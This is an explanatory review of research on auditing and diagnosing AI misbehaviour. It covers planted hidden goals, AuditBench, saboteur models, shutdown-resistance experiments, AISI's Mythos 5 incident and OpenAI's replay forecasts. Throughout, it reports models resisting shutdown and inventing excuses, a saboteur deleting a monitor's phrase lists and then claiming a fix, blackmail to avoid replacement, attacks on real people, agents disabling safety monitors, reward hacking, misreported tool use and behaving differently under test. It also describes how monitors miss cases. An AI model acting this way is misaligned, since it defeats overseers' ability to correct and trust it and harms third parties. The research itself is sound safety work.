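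Anthropic also found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but better at producing variations on a human's idea. This is a serious limit for finding unknown problems, but less so for triage, where the flag already supplies the idea. Researchers have since used Petri to reproduce a real incident.

### Finding a hidden cause

The investigator agent, the third of the July 2025 group, had to explain why a model misbehaved. Anthropic tested it on a model from an earlier exercise, in which four human teams had worked on the same problem. The model had learned 52 unusual habits, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. All of them came from a hidden goal of getting high scores from the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even where those programs were flawed.

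The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal workings. VentureBeat reports that the agent found the root cause in 10% to 13% of its runs. It tended to stick with an early idea. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent read the findings of many investigations and continued from there. Boyer says this second agent started from ten randomly chosen reports and that each original run took three to eight hours.

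If 10% to 13% of reports contain the right answer, a random set of ten will include at least one correct report about 65% to 75% of the time. The pooled agent succeeded only 42% of the time. So it seems that the agent often had a correct report but failed to distinguish it from the wrong ones, even though it could investigate further. Running more investigations would not fix this problem.

Every run used the same model with the same hidden goal, so the test could not measure how often the agent would report a hidden goal in a model that had none. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agent, and warned that this might make the results unrepresentative.

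Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the single model with 56, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours in separate copies, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations that displayed it, and others from made-up documents. The researchers then trained every copy not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods that differed in strength. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, planting method and method of suppressing confession.

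Before the second round of training, asking the models directly was fairly effective. Models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of the test questions, and those that had learned from conversations on about 9%. The second round cut these rates to about 2% and 1%. It also made the behaviours harder for the investigating agent to find by other means. Models trained on conversations were harder to audit than those trained on documents.

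Sheshadri and colleagues then had a new investigator agent audit each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. When the agent could only hold ordinary conversations with a model, it identified the planted behaviour in about 37% of audits. Flattery and emotional bonding were easy to spot because they appeared in nearly every reply. Behaviours that depend on the circumstances often did not come up, so the agent had no evidence of them.

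Two sets of tools raised the average above 50%. In both, a helper model wrote diverse prompts, ran them on the target and gave the agent all the replies. One of these tools makes the target write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The model had learned this behaviour from conversations with such researchers, so when asked to write a user's message, it produced lines like "I am a researcher from Anthropic". When the agent sent those lines back as user messages, the model began praising it, and the agent worked out the rule.

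Tools that examine the model's internal workings did less well on average, with some exceptions. The best of them answers questions in plain language about the target's internal activity. On one group of models trained on documents, it raised detection of the bias against AI regulation from 0% to 88%.

A tool that reveals good evidence does not always help the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the tools' output separately and found that some tools reliably exposed the planted behaviour but barely changed the agent's success rate. Agents often used a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. They also followed false leads and sometimes mistook the planted behaviour for an incidental quirk. The pooled investigations of July 2025 may have failed for the same reason.

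AuditBench carefully tests how often agents miss planted behaviours, but it provides almost no information about false reports. An agent could name up to ten candidate behaviours at the end of each audit, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted one. If an agent always named ten and succeeded in half of its audits, only about one candidate in 20 would be the planted behaviour. That would be fine for a researcher looking for ideas, but a triage team would have to investigate the other 19. Every model in the set also had a planted behaviour, so an agent could never be correct in concluding that nothing was wrong.

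### When some of the models are harmless

A smaller experiment did include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training. Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

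He identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. In one transcript, a saboteur was asked to repair a program that monitored other AI systems and kept crashing. It stopped the crashes by deleting the lists of suspicious phrases the program searched for, then reported that the program was fixed.

The auditing agent alone exposed only one of the three, although its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly. The agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a single report and a set of average scores. All five models occasionally misbehaved in a general, erratic way, which hid the few damning cases. Bowman found those cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, which a triage system that reports only averages would have left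 out.

Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as the deployed version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the harmless models scored clearly worse. Using the deployed version as the standard for these five models would have caught the saboteurs and also cast suspicion on the two harmless ones.

Of Anthropic's experiments described here, only this one measured both false accusations and missed saboteurs in the final verdict, and it is far too small to estimate the rate of either. It included only two harmless models, and an auditor that wrongly accused 78% of such models would still accuse neither one time in 20. One of the two had given a plainly false report while acting as a monitor, so flagging that transcript would have been correct even though accusing the model of sabotage would not. The saboteurs made no effort to hide,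 and Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler or more evasive ones remain untested.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

It is uncertain how far these results apply to behaviours that nobody planted, which are the ones developers mostly worry about. Anthropic warned in July 2025 that planted behaviours might not be representative of those in real models. For instance, a standing instruction to defer to users applies in every conversation, whereas a natural fault may appear only in rare circumstances.

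In AuditBench, the same 14 behaviours were much easier to find when the models had learned them from documents than when they had learned them from conversations. Detection rates for behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty therefore depend partly on how the model learned them, so no single rate could carry over to a new model. The technique that exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers also relied on the model having trained on their conversations, so it might not work on a fault that arose by accident.

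Some direct evidence comes from real models, and it is mixed. The red-teaming agent detected Claude Opus 4's tendency to drift into blissful spiritual talk, which nobody had planted. When Bloom measured how strongly four Claude models favoured their own work, it ranked them in the same order as Anthropic's earlier hand-built test. But the ranking changed with how much reasoning the model running the test was allowed, and only the least biased model reliably kept its place. According to Boyer's notes, when Anthropic used the investigator agent on production models, it found that they would generate harmful content but failed to find subtler behaviour such as blackmail.

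Nobody can count the missed faults in such cases, because there is no complete list of the model's faults to check against. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in early summer 2025. An outside team may well notice faults that the developer has overlooked, but neither company could know which faults both had missed.

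Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the scores. Marks (2025), who later helped to write *AuditBench*, argued in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that auditing should become a field that advances by improving its measured results. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare with old ones by score. His objection is strong when an agent is searching for unknown problems, since a score based on 14 planted behaviours rewards finding similar behaviours. It is weaker for triage, where somebody has already described the behaviour and researchers can count how often a test confirms true flags and how often it confirms false ones. Counting confirmed false flags requires many more harmless models than the two that Treutlein and colleagues used.

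## Shutdown resistance: editing the scenario to find the cause

When an ordinary commercial model misbehaves, researchers have no planted behaviour to check their explanation against, and the first explanation they think of may be wrong. One way to test an explanation is to edit part of the scenario, run both versions many times and compare how often the behaviour appears. In July 2025, two groups did this with models that kept working after a warning that their computer was about to shut down.

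### The models that kept working

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, reported the behaviour in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and finished the series. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, did so in 79 of 100 runs.

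In those runs, Palisade had not told the models how to treat a shutdown. When it added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three models still interfered in some runs. All three were OpenAI reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction every time. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

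Some readers objected that Palisade had given the models conflicting orders, since a model can't finish its problems if it lets the computer shut down. Palisade therefore tried four clearer wordings, and the strongest gave shutdown "priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often resisted anyway. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite instructions to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Palisade had also made small changes to the set-up that increased resistance, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

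Palisade also asked the models to explain what they had done. Many answered that they had needed to finish the task, and a few claimed that their instructions had told them to override the shutdown. The models also often said that they had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came only from the user, and OpenAI does train its models to put a developer's standing instructions above a user's. Palisade tested this excuse by moving the instruction into the developer's message, which should have reduced the resistance but instead increased it. Palisade could not explain the increase, but concluded that the models had probably made up the excuse afterwards.

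### Conflicting orders or a wish to survive

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the cause in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They built a close copy of Palisade's task and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose written reasoning they could read. Whenever the model didn't allow shutdown despite being told in advance to do so, it had written that it needed to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. This suggested that it resisted because the instructions didn't make clear which of two orders took priority, rather than because it valued its own survival.

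The two explanations predict different results for several edits to the scenario. Some of these predictions come directly from the study, and the rest follow from its reasoning.

| Version of the scenario | Prediction if the orders conflict | Prediction if the model wants to survive | Compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | Low | Low | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | Higher, with some doubt left | Little change | 84% |
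| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | Close to 100% | Some resistance remains | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | Close to 100% | More resistance | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | Close to 100% | Some resistance remains | 100% |

A run counted as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for another problem, which triggered the shutdown. Handing in the answers early counted as a failure, so the 7% in the first row does not mean Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also ran the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, 500 times each, and neither model resisted.

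The last row is the best evidence against a strong drive to keep running. Such a drive would give a model as much reason to resist after the maths problems as before them, yet all three models complied every time.

Besides ranking the instructions, the edit in the third row told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Those runs had counted as failures, so some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from telling the model how to comply. Testing a version with only the ranking would have separated the two effects.

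The edit in the fourth row could have missed a weak wish to survive, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the threat of replacement to a prompt that already produced perfect compliance. A very firm instruction may hide a mild preference. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test, since compliance could have risen or fallen.

Palisade had run a similar test, keeping the instruction to allow shutdown but adding a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. So a threat to the model's existence seems to increase resistance when the instruction to accept shutdown is weak, but make no visible difference when it is strong. This reading is tentative because the two groups used different wordings and only some of the same models.

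### Choosing an edit that can tell explanations apart

The models resisted shutdown more when given Palisade's warning, which is consistent with a wish to survive. But Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction, and a model playing along with a story about a threatened AI would also resist more. Since both explanations predict the increase, the investigator needs an edit for which they predict different results.

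The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how much the choice of edit matters, here with invented percentages. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds between a wish to survive and playing along with a story. If the warning would increase resistance with 90% probability under the first explanation and 80% under the second, seeing an increase moves the odds only to 9 to 8. Suppose another edit would eliminate resistance with 90% probability if the orders conflict and 30% if the model wants to survive. If resistance disappears, even odds become 3 to 1 in favour of conflicting orders. The second edit is much more informative, but it still leaves a one in four chance that the model wants to survive, because a weak wish might also give way to a clear instruction.

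The list of explanations may also be incomplete. A reader of Palisade's post proposed that reasoning models act as if they were still in training, where a program grades the final answer, and try to satisfy an imaginary grader even when this means disobeying written instructions. He rewrote the prompt so that the model would earn points for the shutdown once notified of it. Then he added a line very similar to Palisade's warning that the model would never run again. This line should increase resistance if models want to survive, but have no effect if they want points. Resistance did not rise appreciably. The reader had adjusted his wording on two of the models until it worked well, and warned that their results were therefore less trustworthy.

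Small changes of wording can also introduce unintended associations. Palisade replaced "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down", expecting less resistance if survival was the motive. Resistance fell for o3 but not for the other models. One reader observed that people hardly ever write "allow yourself to be shut down" except in stories about rogue AI, so the original phrase may have suggested such a story to o3. The edit removed both the reference to the model and the possible association with fiction, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

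Gemini's reasoning offers some evidence that models took the scenario for a game. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a judge, with human checks on a sample, to find runs in which Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This happened in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction and in 89% of the much smaller number with one. When a reader objected that the original instructions had been fairly clear, one of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game early might well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

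### Where clearer instructions did not work

Palisade and Google DeepMind disagreed less about the cause than the titles of their posts suggest. One of Palisade's researchers told a reader in a reply that the group had raised a survival drive as one hypothesis but mostly did not find it a good explanation. They disagreed more about whether clear instructions solve the problem.

While Rajamanoharan and Nanda were finishing their study, Palisade published further results in which clearer prompts again failed to eliminate resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own version of the task and found that these worked less well than the ones they had written, although both sets told the model that shutdown came first. They took the difference as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, and concluded that this scenario is too noisy to measure a mild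 wish to survive. The finding is less reassuring for a company that has to write such instructions, because it can't easily know in advance which of two clear sentences will work.

Palisade then extended the work to more models and reported the behaviour in several leading ones in September 2025, according to BlueDot's short replication project, *Shutdown resistance revisited*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the larger experiments, in which a model counted as resisting if it answered further questions after the shutdown notice. The paper accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. In February 2026, Palisade reported resistance in a model that controlled a robot. As before, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour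 in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

None of these rates describes ordinary use, because people rarely interrupt a maths quiz with a shutdown notice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* asks whether the existing evidence supports the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be a catastrophe, which is much stronger than the claim that some systems resist in some situations.

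### When an instruction removes the behaviour

Rajamanoharan and Nanda saw the original behaviour as an accident risk, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They didn't claim that their wording would work in other situations. Users rarely foresee every conflict between their instructions, so a behaviour that disappears when somebody spells out the priorities may still appear in many real tasks.

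A reader of their study argued that the instruction had not removed the cause. A system does better at almost any task if nobody switches it off, so a capable system can be expected to conclude that avoiding shutdown would help, whatever its task is. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. On this view, the models reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help them but gave more weight to an explicit order not to avoid it. Developers can add such an order for shutdown, but they can't list every other harmful step that might help with some task.

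One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. A general rule that certain limits come before the task might control a model that resists only because of the task in its prompt, but the rule might fail if training has given the model a lasting goal of its own. The reader thought the danger was much the same in both cases, because a model could work out again in each session that staying switched on is useful.

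An experiment could address part of this disagreement. The reader predicted that only an instruction about shutdown would stop the resistance, and that a general statement, such as that the model's real goal is to obey the user's intent, would not. The researcher expected the same result, but because the model would still not know what the user intended in such a strange situation. Separating these explanations would require a scenario in which the user's intent is obvious but no instruction mentions shutdown.

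Removing the conflict between orders has not always stopped misbehaviour. In an Anthropic experiment, models working for a fictional company discovered that another model would replace them, and some blackmailed an executive to prevent it. Most models still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic removed their explicit goal and stated that the replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion that the scenario was artificial. The explanation that fits the maths task may therefore not apply to other forms of resistance.

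### Editing what a model believes about its target

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real outsiders during a test of its hacking skills at the UK's AI Security Institute. AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. The test allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs.

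AISI's records showed whether the attack had happened, but not why. Mythos 5 had reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. This could have been an honest mistake, or the model could have favoured that conclusion because it allowed the model to continue.

To find out, AISI placed the model in simulated copies of the test, as described in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Each run started from the same summary of what Mythos 5 had done so far. AISI then edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the attacks had been an honest mistake, this correction should have reduced them, but the attack rate did not fall.

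AISI also compared what the model did with what it said. From the same starting points, it let the model carry on in some runs and asked it in others whether going ahead would cause harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't simply unaware of the harm. But asking the question may have made the model think about harm, which it might not have done while working on the task.

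The target in these copies was simulated, whatever the summary claimed. A model that disbelieved the summary would have been right, and would have had no reason to behave differently because of the edit. Järviniemi and colleagues answer that the model's stated reasons for thinking the target was simulated were invalid, as they had been in the original incident, where the people were real. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it may be in a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

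AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning, partly because Mythos 5 never made the opposite mistake of giving bad reasons to think a target was real. This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that has met mostly simulated people in training and testing would expect to meet more of them, and would make mistakes in the same direction without any motive. AISI could distinguish between these explanations by giving the model some tasks in which believing that a person is simulated would make it stop. The model would then tend to conclude that people are real if its reasoning were motivated, but not if its mistakes came from a habit formed in training.

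### OpenAI's unexplained incidents

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal agents had weakened its monitoring while working on coding tasks (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). The company had no satisfying explanation. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno disattivato il sistema di monitoraggio* describes the two candidate explanations. The agents may have been harmlessly over-persistent, without understanding why monitoring matters, or they may have a tendency to evade monitoring.

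Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI plans to use three methods to decide between them. It will build paired evaluations (scenarios that differ in one chosen respect), resample how agents continue from the same point, and study the models' internal activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

A useful pair of scenarios might give an agent a coding job in which a component gets in the way. In one version the component is a safety monitor, and in the other it is an equally inconvenient program that measures the job's memory use. If the agent is just too persistent in finishing the job, it should remove both about equally often. If it removes the monitor in 30% of runs and the memory program in 5%, persistence alone can't explain the difference.

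Over-persistence and a failure to understand monitoring also need separate tests, although OpenAI's harmless explanation combines them. Adding a sentence that explains what the monitor is for should stop an agent from removing it out of misunderstanding, but may have little effect on an agent that will remove any obstacle. Another pair of tests could use a job that the monitor doesn't obstruct, so that an agent that still removes it has no task-related reason to do so. This resembles the version of the maths task in which shutdown came only after the work was done.

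Resampling from a point in the transcript would show whether the incident was rare or what the agent usually does from there. Investigators can also resample from successively later points in it and look for the step after which the behaviour becomes much more likely. If the rate jumps after an ambiguous instruction, that instruction may be the cause, and the next test would be to edit it.

Activations might reveal a motive that the agent's written reasoning omits, but they also need interpretation. Activity associated with thoughts about monitoring would appear whether the agent was planning to evade the monitor or trying to understand an instruction about it. The tools for examining internal workings in *AuditBench* also had mixed results, even with planted behaviours.

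Another difficulty for paired evaluations is that models can behave differently in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a November 2026 OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote that they were being tested. They wrote the same in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

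A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a malicious instruction to resist. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the matching between tests and real sessions was approximate. The guesses also weren't randomly assigned, so the warnings may have been more confusing in the runs with wrong guesses. Stating the purpose of the test in half of the runs would show how much the guess itself matters. The results imply that both versions in each of OpenAI's monitoring pairs should look equally like a test, and like a test of the same thing.

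### How much of the work a program can do

ROGUE-AI and Petri already automate much of the work of building and varying scenarios. Infobae describes OpenAI auditing agents that use large amounts of computing power to search for failures, and that found models that had used other people's credentials or fabricated records. OpenAI reports that models can diagnose misbehaviour from the course of a conversation, for instance when a user becomes steadily more discouraged, and that more capable models are better at detecting it. These methods find or describe failures, but somebody still has to test the proposed diagnosis against a rival explanation.

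In the shutdown dispute, the useful explanation came from people who read what Gemini had written before it acted. Palisade could not do the same for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not show users their full reasoning. Reading the reasoning may also become less helpful for developers who have access to it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns of a weakening in several of the properties that let monitors follow what an AI system is doing. An investigator who can't read the reasoning can still edit a scenario and count the results, but will find it harder to work out which edits to try.

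## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: replaying real conversations

Editing a scenario can help explain a behaviour, but measuring how common it is requires real customer conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which removes the last answer from old ChatGPT conversations and has another model write a new one.

OpenAI built Deployment Simulation to forecast how a model would behave after release, but it can also help investigate flagged behaviours. Forecasting how often a new model will misreport its own work requires a method for counting such cases in ordinary conversations, and the same method can measure how common a flagged behaviour is.

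### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI draws a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT traffic and removes everything after each message from its conversation. The remaining text is a prefix, the part of a transcript that stays fixed while a model generates what follows. The new model then answers each prefix in an environment that imitates ChatGPT.

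In the third step, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking, and OpenAI adds any important ones to its list. It finalises a grader, which is a set of instructions for a judge, for each behaviour on the list. The share of answers that the judge marks as showing a behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the resulting rates with the forecasts.

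The new model writes only one answer per prefix, because the user's next message was a reply to the old model. The method can therefore miss behaviour that develops over several exchanges. In early experiments, simulating more exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Fixing the graders in advance stops OpenAI from adjusting them to fit the outcome, but a good forecast doesn't show that a grader is accurate. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it adds ten cases per 100,000 to both the forecast and the later count, so they still agree. An error of that size would matter, since half of the behaviours in the study occurred fewer than 20 times per 100,000 answers. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports.

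### Using the same machinery on a flag

Suppose a user flags that ChatGPT claimed to have checked a website when it hadn't. An investigator can write a grader for this kind of false claim and run it on a random sample of real answers. If the model is already in use, those answers exist, so the investigator doesn't need to replay conversations to get them.

Replay can help OpenAI find out whether the next version will behave the same way, or whether changing the standing instructions would fix the problem. OpenAI can run both versions on the same prefixes, so differences in customers' requests can't explain a difference in the rates.

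A behaviour may still exist even if a grader finds no examples of it. The experiments in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) could not measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky prefixes more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but this wouldn't help with a failure that only a new tool makes possible.

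The estimate also applies only to the kinds of conversation in the sample. The study used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, Temporary Chats and conversations with files attached. The estimate would therefore not cover a flag about an assistant in a firm's mailbox.

### How accurate the forecasts were

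The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred ten times per 100,000 answers might have been forecast to occur 15 times.

OpenAI also checked whether the replay predicted the direction of change from one release to the next. It compared the method with its existing tests, which use difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models had behaved badly. When the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. In the remaining case, the replay predicted a fall in disallowed sexual content for GPT-5.2, but the rate rose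 from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

The gap between 92% and 54% partly depends on three of the 13 cases, which concerned extremist content. The difficult prompts never elicited such content from any model, and Williams and colleagues counted those ties as mistakes. The replay got all three cases right, but its rates were so low that about one conversation in a sample of 200,000 separated a rise from a fall. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The 13 cases also cover only disallowed content, because OpenAI had no difficult prompts for deceptive behaviour. Across all the tracked behaviours that changed by that much, the replay was right 84% of the time.

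Predicting the rate itself was harder. A simple rule that needs no replay is to assume that each behaviour will be as common as it was in the last release. OpenAI preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat this rule for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
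|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). If neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two thirds of the time. The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right, which gives common behaviours a lot of weight. The replay's success with misreported tools almost exactly offset its failure with invented facts, but its failure with the calculator counted heavily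 against it.

Where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay's estimate was closer than the simple rule's for 8 of 11 behaviours. Where the rate changed by less, the replay's estimate was closer for only 3 of 9. This favours the replay, because large changes matter most for a decision to release. But nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change, so it isn't possible to rely on the replay only for those.

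OpenAI registered one set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, it improved its replay and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected a copying error that had favoured the replay. The replay did not convincingly beat the simple rule with either set of forecasts, before or after the correction.

### Calculator hacking

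The last row of the table refers to what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaved as though it had run a web search. Someone who asked for 17% of 2,340, for instance, might believe the model had looked something up when it had only done a calculation. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, where a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

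OpenAI later ran its audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the real release. The old conversations came from GPT-5, which didn't have this behaviour, so searching them for misbehaviour would not have revealed it. It appeared only when GPT-5.1 wrote new answers. The audit could find it without anyone thinking of it in advance, whereas the tests OpenAI used for GPT-4o in April 2025 could find only what somebody had thought to measure.

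This is encouraging, but it is one success, with a fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred more than about three times per 100,000 answers, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

A related experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed one known kind at a time from the monitor's instructions. Of the cases it had previously rated 3, the monitor still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3. Staff mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many of these.

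For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, down from 11.0 in the previous release. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Calculator hacking had become three times as common, but anyone using the prediction to decide which flags were urgent would have put it near the bottom of the list.

Such an error can have two sources. The replay environment may differ from the real ChatGPT, or customers may have started asking for different things. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated these by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on the older ones from GPT-5.2. With the same model and the same conversations, any difference between the replayed rate and the real rate must come from the environment. The difference between the two replays comes from the change in conversations. The two sources multiply:

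forecast / actual = (replay on old conversations / replay on new ones) × (replay on new conversations / actual)

Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, the replay on new conversations gives 10, and the replay on old ones gives 8. The environment reduced the rate to a third, and using older conversations reduced it by only another fifth. In other cases, one error can raise the estimate while the other lowers it, so a forecast can be accurate by chance.

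The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed it. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so a small difference in how the replay presented that tool could have changed how often the model used it. This doesn't explain why calculator hacking was more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2.

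Before relying on a replay, an investigator can similarly check whether replaying the current model on its own conversations gives roughly the known rate of a behaviour. If it doesn't, failing to reproduce a flagged behaviour in the replay is weak evidence against the flag. OpenAI ran this check before releasing GPT-5.5 and found that GPT-5.4's replayed and real rates differed. It warned that its estimates sometimes had "significant biases". It also suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had made some truthful answers look like invented facts.

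The real rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. A prevalence figure for a flagged behaviour should therefore come from recent conversations and include a date.

### Why agents are harder to replay

A chatbot's answer depends mostly on the conversation, which the operator has saved. But a coding agent may call outside tools hundreds of times in one session, and each result depends on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

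OpenAI therefore has another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. Bloom and Petri simulate tools in the same way, but OpenAI gives its simulator four aids drawn from real records:

- the original session, so that a repeated command gets its original result, including any temporary failure
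- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that need no outside access
- a database of real tool calls and their results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

OpenAI tested the simulator on sessions drawn from about 120,000 in which its own staff had used coding agents. A judge saw the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

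Even when a simulation looks realistic, the agent may not misbehave as often as it does in real use. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, mostly within the margin of error. This is better evidence than a realistic appearance, although the original and replayed sessions used the same model. The first of the aids described earlier becomes less useful when a new model takes a different route from the old one, which is also when its behaviour is likely to differ. OpenAI could use only sessions for which it had the complete code, so the results may not carry over to work that depends heavily on outside systems.

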